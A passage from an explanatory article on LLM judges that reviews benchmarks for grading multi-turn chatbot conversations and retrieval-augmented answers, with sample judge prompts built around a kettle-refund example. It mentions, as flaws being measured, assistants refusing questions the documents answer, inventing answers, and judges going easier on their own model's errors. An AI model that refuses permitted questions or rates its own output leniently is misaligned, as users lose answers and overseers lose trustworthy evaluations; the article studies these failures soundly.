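The method also takes a lot of work. Trained people needed an average of 74 minutes to finish a whole test case, including the conversation, when they started from a conversation drafted by models, and 154 minutes when they started from nothing. At 74 minutes each, 273 cases take about 335 hours.

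A single question can also be too narrow. An assistant that refuses to suggest any dessert passes the nut question because it has suggested nothing with nuts. Questions can also differ in which answer counts as a pass. In *MultiChallenge*, "yes" is supposed to mean that the reply passed, but for the nut question printed in the paper, "yes" means that it failed. Question writers should store the passing answer with each question.

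A team can write questions in advance for a fixed set of test conversations that it runs before each release, but it won't have any for yesterday's customer conversations. A model could read each conversation and write a question for it, but the model would have to notice the closed card by itself, which is the difficult part of judging the conversation.

### Finding a planted flaw

In May 2026, Tang and colleagues tested judges on that part. For *RankJudge*, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same document, which was a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report. In each pair, one conversation had no flaws and the other had one flaw in one reply. The judge was given the document and had to find the flaw.

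The two conversations were written separately, because if one had been an edited copy of the other, a judge could have just looked for the difference. The clean conversation also had to include the same opportunity for the flaw. For example, where the flaw was an invented answer, the user in the clean conversation also asked something the document couldn't answer, and the assistant said so.

The flaws were subtle. In one pair, a user asks whether certain switches in a training method are learned or chosen. The flawed reply correctly explains how the method chooses them, but then says the material doesn't settle whether they take part in backpropagation, the usual way of training a neural network, when the paper states that they don't.

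| Flaw | What the assistant does | Does the judge need an earlier turn? | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Conflicts with its own earlier, correct reply | Yes | 88 |
| Forgotten instruction | Breaks a direction the user gave early on | Yes | 79 |
| Missing clarification | Picks one meaning of an ambiguous question without asking | Sometimes | 103 |
| Evasion | Gives details but avoids the central point | Rarely | 108 |
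| Disorganization | Buries the answer in a muddled reply | No | 30 |
| Invented answer | Answers confidently where the document is silent | No | 104 |
| Unnecessary refusal | Claims not to know what the document states | No | 140 |

Only the first two flaws, which account for 167 of the 652 pairs, always require the judge to compare turns. The judge must search every turn for the flaw, but for most pairs it could recognize the flaw from a single exchange and the document, so *RankJudge* is a less demanding test of memory than its subject suggests.

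A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, names the turn with the flaw and identifies the type of flaw. When each conversation has three turns, a random guess has a 1 in 42 chance of getting all three answers right (1/2 × 1/3 × 1/7). Unlike ordinary pairwise tests, this rules out judges that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

The labels come from the instructions given to GPT-5.5, so no independent people decided which conversation was better. GPT-5.5 also checked the pairs, and 821 of the first 1,200 passed. Tang and colleagues then examined 120 pairs themselves and found 17 to be ambiguous or mislabelled. Under their procedure, they treated a pair as suspicious if the strongest judges consistently missed it while weaker ones got it right. This is a practical way to find bad labels, but it may slightly inflate the strongest judges' scores. They also removed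 the hardest 5% of pairs, where bad labels were most common, and all pairs on which every judge got the same result.

Tang and colleagues found large differences among the 21 judges, which they rated on the Elo scale used in chess. Each pair counts as an opponent that the judge either beats or loses to, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first at 1959, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, ranked last at 762. Missing clarifications were the hardest flaw, with a median rating of 1525. Against a pair with that rating, the formula gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a 92% chance of success and gpt-oss-20b about 1%. Unnecessary refusals and invented answers were the easiest, with a median of 849, and gpt-oss-20b has a 38% chance against a pair with that rating.

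Weak judges overused the evasion label. The lowest-ranked judge applied it to more than half of the pairs, 41.6 percentage points above its true share of about 17%, although the prompt warned against defaulting to the most common-looking category. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share was within two points of the truth for every type, so the types are distinguishable. A team that uses a cheap judge to count how often its chatbot is evasive, contradicts itself or forgets instructions could easily fix the wrong problem.

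When Tang and colleagues stopped requiring judges to name the right type of flaw, the judges' ranking hardly changed (a Spearman correlation of 0.97). The judges that mislabel some flaws are mostly the ones that miss others.

The model that writes the flaws also affects the results. In a smaller version of the test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh as a judge, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first both times. Tang and colleagues call the two shifts self-preference, but one model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a preference for its own writing can't explain them. A more likely explanation is that a model easily recognizes the kind of flaw it would write itself. A team that plants errors to test a judge should have a model other than the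 judge write them.

Most teams don't have a flawless version of each conversation to compare against. Tang and colleagues therefore also had the judges score conversations one at a time from 1 to 10, using a sample of 100 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the clean conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges the gap was less than 1 point, so their scores would be of little use for picking out bad conversations. The judges' rankings under pairwise comparison and individual scoring had a correlation of 0.81, so the best judge for comparing two conversations isn't necessarily the best for scoring one.

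### Four better prompts that were not enough

Tang and colleagues rewrote the prompt for Opus 4.7 in four ways, based on its mistakes in the main test, where it did worse than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. The first rewrite added hints for flaws that are easy to confuse with evasion. The second made the judge compare two or three possible labels before choosing one. The third combined a similar comparison with firm rules, such as that asking an unhelpful question never counts as a missing clarification. The fourth had the judge first answer five diagnostic questions, such as whether the flawed reply conflicts with anything the assistant said earlier.

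None of the prompt changes brought Opus 4.7 up to the accuracy of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, though they may have had some effect. The original prompt already defined all seven flaws, so the changes only refined a detailed prompt. Tang and colleagues attribute Opus 4.7's lower accuracy to the way it sets its own thinking length. It used an average of 549 tokens (word fragments) per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But longer thinking doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since several mid-ranked judges used between 7,000 and 10,000 tokens.

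This need not contradict *MultiChallenge*, where changing the prompt made a huge difference. The *MultiChallenge* questions told the judge what to look for, while the *RankJudge* rewrites gave only general advice. An equivalent question in *RankJudge* would be "Does the second reply claim that the material leaves open whether the switches take part in backpropagation?" Even the weakest judge could probably answer that, but it would no longer have to find the flaw itself.

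So the results are compatible, although neither experiment tested this explanation directly. A direct test would give the same judges both kinds of prompt on the same conversations. Testing a judge as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro would be particularly useful, to see how much case-specific questions still help it. I would guess less than they helped GPT-4o, but I am extrapolating from one model to another, and a team can check this on a few dozen of its own conversations.

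The two methods suit different jobs. For a fixed set of test conversations, it is worth writing the questions once, and a cheap judge can then answer them after every change to the chatbot. For live conversations, the choice of judge matters more, but the judge need not be the most expensive one. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, came sixth in *RankJudge* at less than a tenth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's price per pair.

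### Do judges overrate long conversations?

Shil and Samui argue that LLM judges reward fluent replies and overlook contradictions several turns apart. Their alternative, *SKG-Eval*, uses a language model only to extract facts from each turn, such as "skipping breakfast – slows – metabolism". A program stores these facts and compares new ones with old ones, checking for negations, opposites and changed numbers, and measuring how similar the facts are in meaning. It makes an exception where the user has asked for a change.

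Human ratings offer some support for the method. Three people rated a sample of conversations, with a kappa of 0.71 between them. For whole *MultiChallenge* conversations, the correlation with their ratings was 0.74 for *SKG-Eval* and 0.61 for GPT-4o with the full history. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because Shil and Samui asked the raters to consider relevance, consistency with the history and logical coherence, which are the three components of their own score, and gave GPT-4o a much shorter instruction.

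The claim that judges overrate conversations rests on a different, weaker test. Six models took part in six short conversations designed to provoke particular contradictions. An unnamed LLM judge gave them scores between 0.95 and 0.99, while *SKG-Eval* gave them between 0.71 and 0.77. Shil and Samui treat the gap as a sign that the judge is too lenient. It could equally mean that *SKG-Eval* is too strict, because for this test they report only a human ranking of the six models, with no human scores on the same scale.

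*SKG-Eval* reproduced that ranking exactly. For the judge, Shil and Samui report a Kendall's tau of 0.73. Kendall's tau is another measure of agreement between rankings, calculated as the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. By the scores in their table, the judge put 10 of the 15 pairs of models in the human order and 5 in the opposite order, which gives (10 − 5) / 15 = 0.33. The correct figure is worse for the judge and would have strengthened their argument, but six models and six conversations are too few to support firm conclusions.

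Shil and Samui report that other evaluators agree less with people as *MultiChallenge* conversations get longer. Their results include groups of conversations with 11 to 20, 21 to 30 and more than 30 turns, but no conversation in the published benchmark has more than ten. Unless they extended the conversations without mentioning it, those results can't come from *MultiChallenge*. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that judges get worse as conversations get longer, though they may well do so.

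Whether a lenient judge is a problem depends on how its scores are used. If it adds the same 0.2 to every conversation's score, it will still rank two versions of a chatbot correctly, but an alarm set for scores below 0.8 may never go off. A team can check the judge by having people score some of the conversations on the same scale, then comparing both the order of the scores and their average.

### What many turns add to the base prompt

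The new lines for the kettle conversation might look like this. They replace the base prompt's task, material and output format, and add three criteria.

```
TASK: Decide whether the assistant's last reply dealt properly
with the customer's request. Use the earlier messages to work
out what the customer needs.
MATERIAL: The complete conversation, with numbered turns:
{conversation}
ADDED CRITERIA:
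- The reply respects every relevant fact and instruction the
  customer has given. If the customer changed one, use the latest.
- The reply does not contradict an earlier reply, unless the
  assistant openly corrects a mistake.
- If the request is still ambiguous after reading the earlier
  messages, and the answer depends on its meaning, the assistant
  asks.
OUTPUT: Quote any earlier message that the reply conflicts with
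and give its turn number, or write NONE. Then one sentence of
reasoning, and the verdict on its own line.
```

The complete conversation goes into one prompt because GPT-4 lost track of earlier replies when the turns were split across prompts. The exception for changed instructions keeps the judge from penalizing an assistant for doing what the customer asks. Asking for a turn number, an idea from *RankJudge*, lets a person check a verdict without rereading the whole conversation. Nobody has tested this exact wording, so a team should try it on conversations that people have already graded.

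To grade the whole conversation, the team would change the task to cover every reply and add a rule such as "One false statement about money, delivery or the customer's rights fails the conversation." The judge should list each failed turn so that an average score doesn't hide one bad reply.

If the kettle conversation is part of a fixed test set, the team can also add a question written for it:

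```
QUESTION: Does the reply say that the money will go to the card
used for the purchase?
PASSING ANSWER: NO
```

With either version, the judge now has enough information to fail the reply for sending the money to a closed card. It still lacks the shop's limit of ten working days for a refund, because the returns policy isn't in the conversation.

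## Retrieval-augmented answers: judging against the documents or against the facts

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model writes its answer from passages that a search has turned up.

A judge given the shop's returns policy can catch the wrong time limit in the kettle reply. It can then separately check whether the policy supports the reply and whether the reply is true.

### Faithfulness and correctness

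An answer is *faithful*, or *grounded*, if the supplied documents support it, and *correct* if it is true, whatever the documents say. An answer can be either one without the other. Suppose the policy page gives a limit of ten working days and doesn't mention bank statements.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The page supports it | "Refunds take up to ten working days." The page is up to date. | "Refunds take up to ten working days." The shop has since moved to fifteen and forgotten to update the page. |
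| The page doesn't support it | "The refund will appear as a credit on your card statement." | "Refunds take up to five working days." |

The distinction matters because the two failures need different fixes. If an answer is faithful to the documents but false, the shop should fix its documents or its search. If the answer is unfaithful, the problem is in the model that wrote it or in its instructions.

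An answer can be faithful but false even when every document is accurate, because the search may retrieve the wrong one. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a system for screening possible breaches of environmental law, notes that a report citing a wrongly retrieved condition can still count as faithful. For the shop, this would be like accurately quoting another country's returns policy.

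Good answers can also be poorly supported. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), an entry in a contest on answering scientific questions, GPT-5.5 generally had the highest official leaderboard scores. But it scored only 0.417 on how well the cited passages supported its claims, compared with 0.758 for a system built to correct its own citations. The entrants conclude that GPT-5.5 answered mostly from what it had learned in training. Whether that is a fault depends on the application, since a lawyer needs to know where an answer came from, while a student may only care that it is right.

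A judge can't measure faithfulness without the documents, though some studies have asked it to. In *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026), a comparison of search methods, the judge rated faithfulness from 1 to 5 after seeing only the question and the answer. The paper acknowledges this limitation, but the resulting score measures how plausible an answer sounds. Judging correctness requires a reference answer or a judge that knows the subject. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) uses separate judge calls for the two, comparing the answer with the retrieved passages for faithfulness and with a reference answer for correctness.

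Faithfulness should be easier to judge than correctness, since the evidence is in the prompt. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Unjamming Deferrals*, though the support is fragile. They built a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams and tested it on 43 questions. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 to 2 for groundedness and for correctness. Agreement between GPT-5.4 and the people, measured by kappa, was 0.40 for groundedness and only 0.14 for correctness.

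Those figures come from the deployed chatbot, which runs a compressed version of a small Llama model. With the uncompressed model, the order reversed, with a kappa of 0.39 for groundedness and 0.46 for correctness. The human raters' agreement with each other also changed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.89 for groundedness and 0.69 for correctness on the deployed chatbot, but 0.66 and 0.64 on the uncompressed one. The study therefore doesn't establish that groundedness is easier to judge in general.

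It does contain a practical warning. People scored the deployed chatbot's correctness 0.19 points lower than the uncompressed one's, while the judge's scores differed by only about 0.04. A team relying on the judge would have missed most of the loss. (The two versions also ran on different services with different code, so compression may not be the whole cause.)

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

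The usual way to measure faithfulness is to break the answer up. The judge lists the separate claims in the answer and compares each with the passages. A claim is *supported* if the passages state or imply it, *contradicted* if they state something incompatible, and *absent* if they don't address it. A program then calculates the score:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a customer asks how returns work and the assistant replies: "You can return a faulty kettle within 30 days, and we pay the postage. We refund the full price within five working days. Your bank will text you when the money arrives."

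| Claim | What the policy says | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can return a faulty kettle within 30 days | Faulty goods: 30 days | Supported |
| The shop pays the return postage | Free return label for faulty goods | Supported |
| The shop refunds the full price | Full refund for faulty goods | Supported |
| The refund takes up to five working days | Up to ten working days | Contradicted |
| The bank will text the customer | Nothing | Absent |

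The score is 3/5, or 0.6. An answer with three supported claims and two harmless remarks about banks would also score 0.6, although it would not mislead anyone about the refund. Padding the answer with five more sentences copied from the policy would raise the score to 8/10, or 0.8, without correcting the time limit. A team should therefore count contradicted claims separately.

Es and colleagues introduced RAGAS, the best-known program for this calculation, in 2023. It needs no reference answer and uses only two labels, supported and not supported, so a contradiction lowers the score no more than an unsupported aside does. ARES appeared the same year. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGAS as relying on specialized prompts and ARES as relying on evaluators trained with synthetic data.

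Researchers still use RAGAS with newer judges. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) pairs it with GPT-5.1 and asks for one-sentence answers, partly to reduce the variation that comes from splitting answers into claims. Such short answers make the score coarse, since an answer with two claims can only get 0, 0.5 or 1.

### How claim scores go wrong

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can change its meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Splitting this into the smallest possible claims produces "France has a population of 64.5 million", and a source that counts the overseas departments would contradict that. Keeping the whole sentence as one claim avoids this problem, but then a wrong year makes the entire claim false.

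They solve this by checking the core claim together with its qualifiers but counting each part separately. The France sentence has three parts: the population, the date and the exclusion. If only the date is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3 instead of 0.

The gain over older methods was small. Liu and colleagues compared automatic scores for 157 ChatGPT-written biographies with scores based on human labels. With their main judge model, the average error was 0.082 for their method, 0.085 for one that uses the smallest claims and 0.090 for one that keeps whole claims together. The human scores were based on small claims, which may have put the whole-claim method at a disadvantage. Careful splitting may also matter more for a returns policy, which is mostly conditions and exceptions, than for biographies, which contain many simple facts.

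Models seem to rarely misstate an answer when they split it into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, for example because of an unclear "he" or "it".

**Dropped qualifiers.** Sometimes the answer itself drops the qualifier. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) gave two models short reference texts and three-part questions that the texts only partly covered. Without instructions on how to use the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the text and point out any gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

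The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations. "Most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the required score is 6.5, and "many job sites prohibit bots" became "No". Judges often accept such changes. Haiku 4.5 flagged an added or exaggerated claim in 2% of its own answers to covered parts, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged one in 17% of the same answers. For Llama's answers, the rate rose from 8% with Haiku as the judge to 19% with Sonnet.

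People find these cases hard too. Mohammadi's first rubric had no category for a correct answer with an unsupported addition, and the judge and the author agreed on 28 of 30 parts (kappa 0.89). Once the rubric had that category, they agreed on 18 of 30 (kappa 0.45), and five of the twelve disagreements were the author's mistakes. Agreement had been high because the first rubric ignored the difficult distinction. This was a pilot with 30 cases and one human labeller, so the exact rates mean little, but anyone who adds a category to a rubric should expect to measure agreement again.

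A judge may mark a claim as supported by the documents because it knows the claim is true, or reject a supported claim because it believes the claim is false. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the second error with reference answers instead of retrieved passages. They replaced the right answer to a factual question with a wrong one, such as an unrelated person's name in place of the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. They then asked judges only whether a candidate answer matched the reference. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would give. The worst errors were rejections of candidates that matched the false reference.

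Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation that larger models don't overcome, but in their own results GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. Models trained to reason before answering may lose less accuracy. On the same science questions, Qwen 3 30B lost 49.3 points and its reasoning version lost 13.8. But prompting GPT-4o to reason increased its loss from 48.7 to 66.2 points. A stronger instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss to 34.1.

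The problem was worst for well-known, stable facts and mildest for facts that change quickly. A judge has probably never learned how long a particular shop takes to refund a kettle, so it is less likely to overrule the shop's policy. The risk is greater when it judges a medical or legal assistant.

**Empty answers.** The answer "Our shop has a returns policy" contains one claim, which the policy supports, so it scores 1.0. As Liu and colleagues point out, a score that measures only the share of supported claims favors answers with little information. Detecting missing information requires a separate list of the facts a complete answer should contain, the *nuggets* mentioned earlier. An answer with no claims gives 0/0, so the program needs a rule for this case.

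### Refusals, conflicting passages and partial support

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues built FaithEval to test how models answer from documents in three situations: the passages don't contain the answer, they disagree with one another, or they contradict what is generally known. A judge prompt needs a rule for each. The rule for the third depends on whether the judge is grading faithfulness to the documents or factual correctness. If it is grading faithfulness, a claim that repeats a false passage counts as supported.

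Refusals are harder to judge because a reply such as "I can't find that in our policy" is the best possible answer if the policy doesn't cover the question, but a failure if it does. Some scoring schemes ignore this difference. The judge in *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* gave every refusal a zero on all criteria, so a system that invented an answer would outscore one that correctly refused. *RefusalBench* (2025) separately measures how often a model correctly answers questions that the documents can answer and how often it correctly refuses the rest.

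RAGAS can also penalize correct refusals. When Mohammadi ran it on 20 answers, all scored below 1, including the five that the author considered free of unsupported claims. RAGAS counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim, along with advice and simple arithmetic. If any score below 1 counts as a failure, RAGAS agreed with the author on 15 of the 20 answers, the same number as failing every answer would. Mohammadi's own judge prompt agreed on 19.

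Many real questions fall between these cases, because the documents answer one part and not another. Mohammadi's solution is a separate verdict for each part of the question. The prompt also has rules for borderline wording:

- A hedge doesn't cancel a claim. "I don't know, but it usually takes a week" still claims that it usually takes a week.
- Advice isn't a claim unless it states a fact.
- A paraphrase with the same meaning is fine, but turning "may" into "will" adds a claim.

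Franzone and colleagues use a simpler rule for partial support. If the passages don't support the answer's main conclusion, the answer is unsupported. If they support the main conclusion but not a secondary claim, the answer is partially supported. This rule is easier to apply to long legal answers, but the judge has to identify the main conclusion. In the returns example, a customer who wants to know when the money will come and one who wants to know about postage would choose different main conclusions.

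The judge also needs a rule for how much inference an answer may make. Asgari and colleagues found that forbidding inference altogether is too strict, because their generic checks marked many good answers that combined several passages as failures.

Claim-by-claim scoring is harder when passages conflict, because a claim can be both supported and contradicted. If a shop's old help page promises refunds within five working days and its current policy says ten, a judge that stops at the first match will accept either number. The shop has to choose a rule, such as requiring the assistant to report the conflict or to follow the newer page. A general prompt can't supply this rule, and the judge needs the documents' dates to apply it.

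### ContextualJudgeBench and the order of criteria

When a judge compares two answers, separate scores don't show which is better if one is more complete and the other more faithful. In March 2025, Xu and colleagues proposed applying the criteria in a fixed order. The judge first checks whether either answer is a refusal and whether refusing was right. If both answers attempt the question, the more faithful one wins. If they are equally faithful, the more complete one wins, and if they tie on that too, the more concise one wins.

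Xu and colleagues support this order with 411 pairs of summaries that people had already rated. The preferred summary was at least as factual as the other in 94% of pairs, but factuality was a yes-or-no score and 301 of the pairs were tied on it. Subtracting the ties shows that people chose the more factual summary in about 85 of the remaining 110 pairs. People therefore don't always put faithfulness first, though doing so is a sensible policy for a shop or a hospital.

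*ContextualJudgeBench* tests whether judges can apply the order. It has 2,000 pairs of answers. Some pairs are based on existing human ratings, and for the others a model wrote or altered one of the answers. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and got credit only if it chose the right answer both times, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows the percentage of pairs that o1 (the best of the 20 models tested), GPT-4o and, where it applies, RAGAS judged correctly.

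| What separates the two answers | o1 | GPT-4o | RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refuses, though the documents have the answer | 96.0 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| One refuses, and the documents lack the answer | 48.4 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4 | 68.0 | 78.8 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2 | 50.8 | 54.4 |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4 | 39.6 | 22.4 |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7 | 56.2 | 23.1 |
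| Conciseness, questions | 15.3 | 12.9 | – |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0 | 22.5 | – |
| Average | 55.3 | 45.8 | – |

The judges were much better at spotting an unnecessary refusal than at recognizing a necessary one. When the documents lacked the answer, o1 reliably preferred the refusal to an invented answer in fewer than half of the pairs. RAGAS did better here. This is compatible with Mohammadi's result, because a refusal in a pair only has to score higher than the invented answer, which it can do with a score well below 1.

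The conciseness scores for questions are below chance, so the judges preferred the wordier answer more often than not. The test's design probably explains part of this. Xu and colleagues made many of the wordier answers by having a model insert quotations from the documents, telling it that this would make the answer more authoritative. A judge whose prompt puts faithfulness first could reasonably prefer an answer with such quotations. The judge prompt also includes an instruction not to let length affect the verdict, which is in tension with a criterion that favours the minimum of information.

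The judges also followed the order of criteria less often than their correct verdicts suggested. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges, and accuracy fell by about 20 points when a correct verdict counted only if the judge had based it on the right criterion. Telling the judges just the criterion that mattered, instead of the whole order, helped only slightly. A majority vote among three judges rarely beat the best of the three.

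Franzone and colleagues use a fixed rule, instead of the judge, to apply the order. The judge labels each answer on its own, one criterion at a time, and the rule then picks the better answer. Their order includes correctness, after faithfulness, and leaves out conciseness. When they repeated the labelling with other judge models, only 1.2% of the preferences reversed, so the method is stable, though the judges could still share the same mistakes.

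The 55% for o1 is old, and current judges would probably do much better, as they do on JudgeBench. Newer results on *ContextualJudgeBench* don't show whether this is true. In September 2026, Franzone and colleagues reported that 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters scored only slightly above the 50% chance level. But they measured which answer each model assigned a higher probability as text, instead of asking it for a verdict, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

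### Eval-Pair Matrix: one altered fact, three writers and three judges

Measuring how often newer judges catch contradictions requires knowing where the contradictions are. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (July 2026), Selvam and Ghosh planted them in the documents instead of the answers. They started with 300 questions and their source passages. For each question, a model picked one fact that the answer depended on and rewrote every passage that mentioned it. For example, one set of passages reported that attendance in the WNBA, the US women's basketball league, rose by 48% in Caitlin Clark's first season, and the model changed this to 35%.

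GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered the questions from the altered passages, and the same three models judged every answer against the original passages. The judges weren't told about the changes. An answer of 35% is therefore faithful to the altered passage but contradicts the original. The errors sound natural because the answering model wasn't asked to make mistakes.

The main results cover the 275 questions for which the alteration passed all quality checks. Not every answer repeated the altered fact, so Selvam and Ghosh had GPT-5.4 classify how each answer treated it.

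| What the answer did | Answers | Verdicts reporting an error |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the altered fact | 405 | 84.6% |
| Gave both the altered and the original fact | 45 | 65.2% |
| Gave the original fact from memory | 14 | 0% |
| Reported that the passages conflict | 18 | 90.7% |
| Refused or found the evidence insufficient | 134 | 38.3% |
| Was off-topic, unusable or silent on the fact | 202 | 4.1% |

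The judges missed about one in seven answers that gave the altered fact, and about a third of those that gave both versions. When they reported an error, they cited a passage containing the altered fact at least 94% of the time, so a person could check the verdict quickly.

Selvam and Ghosh also tested whether judges are more lenient towards their own model's errors. For each answer, they compared the verdict of the model that wrote it with the average of the other two. Among answers that gave the altered fact, the model that wrote the answer reported an error 0.5 points less often (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7), so any leniency towards these errors is small. Models do prefer their own answers when ranking whole answers, and the difference is probably because checking a number against a passage depends less on taste.

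The figures for individual models can reflect how strict each judge is in general. Gemini caught errors in its own answers 6.0 points more often than the other judges caught them, but it was also the strictest judge of everyone's answers. GPT and Grok caught their own errors almost 4 points less often than the other judges did. Averaging over all three writers cancels these differences in strictness, so only the overall figure is much use for measuring judges' leniency toward their own answers.

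In 209 verdicts, the judges also reported errors in answers that had avoided the altered fact. Of these apparent false alarms, 176 concerned refusals or reports of conflict. One reviewer checked 25 and confirmed none as a false alarm. In 22, the judge had identified some other error, such as an answer crediting a lease-accounting rule to the US Securities and Exchange Commission when the passages named a different body. Two answers had given the altered fact after all, and one case was unclear. The sample was small and not random, and the reviewer applied a strict standard, so false alarms may still occur.

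This finding undermines one of the paper's conclusions. On answers that had avoided the altered fact, the model that wrote the answer flagged errors 4.3 points less often than the other judges did (interval −6.6 to −2.0). Selvam and Ghosh argue that this isn't leniency, because these flags aren't false alarms. But if the flags are mostly right, a judge that raises fewer of them is missing real errors in its own answers. The gap disappears without refusals, reports of conflict and off-topic answers, so any leniency seems to apply to those answers.

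The 90.7% for reports of conflict should also be interpreted carefully. A few writers noticed a conflict because the rewriting had missed a passage. Their reports were true of the altered passages, but the judges saw the originals, which agreed with one another. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the judge and the writer read different documents, but not how judges treat an honest report of a conflict they can see. A shop that updates its policy on Monday and judges Sunday's conversations on Tuesday will create the same mismatch unless it stores the retrieved passages with each reply.

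### What retrieved documents add to the base prompt

These lines turn the base prompt into a test of faithfulness. They replace its task, scale and output format, and add material and criteria.

```
TASK: Decide whether the retrieved passages support the
assistant's reply. Use only the passages. A claim that is true
but not in them is ABSENT.
ADDED MATERIAL: The passages the assistant received, each with
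an ID and a date: {passages}
ADDED CRITERIA:
- List each factual claim in the reply, with its conditions,
  dates and words such as "usually" or "up to".
- Label it SUPPORTED, CONTRADICTED or ABSENT. A paraphrase or an
  obvious inference is supported. A claim stronger than the
  passage is not.
- Saying that information is missing is not a claim. A hedge does
  not cancel a claim.
- If the passages do not answer part of the question, the reply
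  must say so. If they do answer it, the reply must not refuse.
- If passages disagree, the reply must follow the most recent one
  or report the disagreement.
- Label claims about what the assistant itself has done ACTION.
  The passages cannot settle them.
SCALE: FAIL if a claim is CONTRADICTED, if an ABSENT claim could
affect what the customer does, or if the reply breaks a rule
above. Otherwise PASS.
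OUTPUT: Each claim with its label and passage ID, then the
verdict on its own line.
```

The verdict depends on the kind of error rather than the fraction of supported claims, so adding supported claims can't make a reply with a wrong time limit pass. The rule about absent claims leaves the judge some discretion, and a stricter team could fail every absent claim. Either way, the team should include some correct refusals when it tests the prompt, because scoring goes wrong most often on those.

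Correctness needs a separate prompt with different material:

```
REFERENCE: A refund takes up to ten working days.
QUESTION: Does the reply agree with the reference on how long
the refund takes?
PASSING ANSWER: YES
```

Someone at the shop has to confirm the reference. If the team copies it from the policy page, this prompt will repeat any error on that page.

With the first prompt, the judge can fail the kettle reply for promising the money within five working days. It should use the label ACTION for the claim that the assistant has refunded the 60 euros, because a returns policy doesn't record whether a refund took place.

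## Retrieval-augmented answers: completeness, citations and human assessors

Suppose a customer asks how to return a faulty kettle and when the refund will arrive. The assistant replies, "You can return a faulty kettle within 30 days. We pay the postage and give you your money back." The reply is faithful to the shop's policy, but the customer still doesn't know how to send the kettle back or how long the refund will take.

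### Counting the facts a good answer needs

*Nugget evaluation* measures how much an answer leaves out. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduced the method in 2003 with human assessors. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, automated it with GPT-4o. It has four steps:

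1. A person or a model reads the relevant documents and lists the facts that a good answer needs. Each fact, or nugget, should be small enough that a reader can decide whether an answer contains it.
2. Each nugget gets a mark for importance. It is *vital* if an answer can't be good without it, and otherwise merely useful (TREC's label is "okay").
3. A person or a judge reads the answer and labels the coverage of each nugget as full, partial or none. The meaning counts, not the wording.
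4. A program calculates the score.

For the question about the faulty kettle, the shop's list might look like this:

| Nugget | Importance | Coverage in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can return faulty goods within 30 days | Vital | Full |
| The shop refunds the full price | Vital | Partial ("your money back" leaves the amount open) |
| The refund takes up to ten working days | Vital | None |
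| Customers print a return label from the shop's website | Vital | None |
| The shop pays the postage | Useful | Full |
| Customers can choose a replacement instead | Useful | None |

TREC's main measure, the strict vital score, ignores useful nuggets and gives no credit for partial coverage:

strict vital score = fully covered vital nuggets / all vital nuggets = 1/4 = 0.25

A softer version gives half credit for partial coverage and half weight to useful nuggets. The reply then scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / (4 + 0.5 × 2) = 2/5 = 0.40.

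Neither score would fall if the reply also promised the money within five working days, because the list contains only facts to look for. Longer answers also tend to cover more nuggets, though TREC limits this by capping answers at 400 words. A team that uses nuggets therefore also needs to check the answer's claims.

### Checking each sentence against its citation

TREC uses *support evaluation* for that second check. The judge compares each sentence of the answer with the passage it cites and labels the support as full (worth 1), partial (0.5) or none (0). A sentence without a citation gets 0. Unlike faithfulness, support evaluation requires the supporting passage to be the one the sentence cites.

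An answer about returning a faulty kettle might have three sentences. The first, "You can return a faulty kettle within 30 days", cites the returns policy, which fully supports it. The second, "We pay the postage and refund you within five working days", cites the same policy, which supports it only partially because it confirms the postage but allows ten days for the refund. The third, "Your bank will text you when the money arrives", has no citation.

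weighted precision = total support / number of citations = (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75

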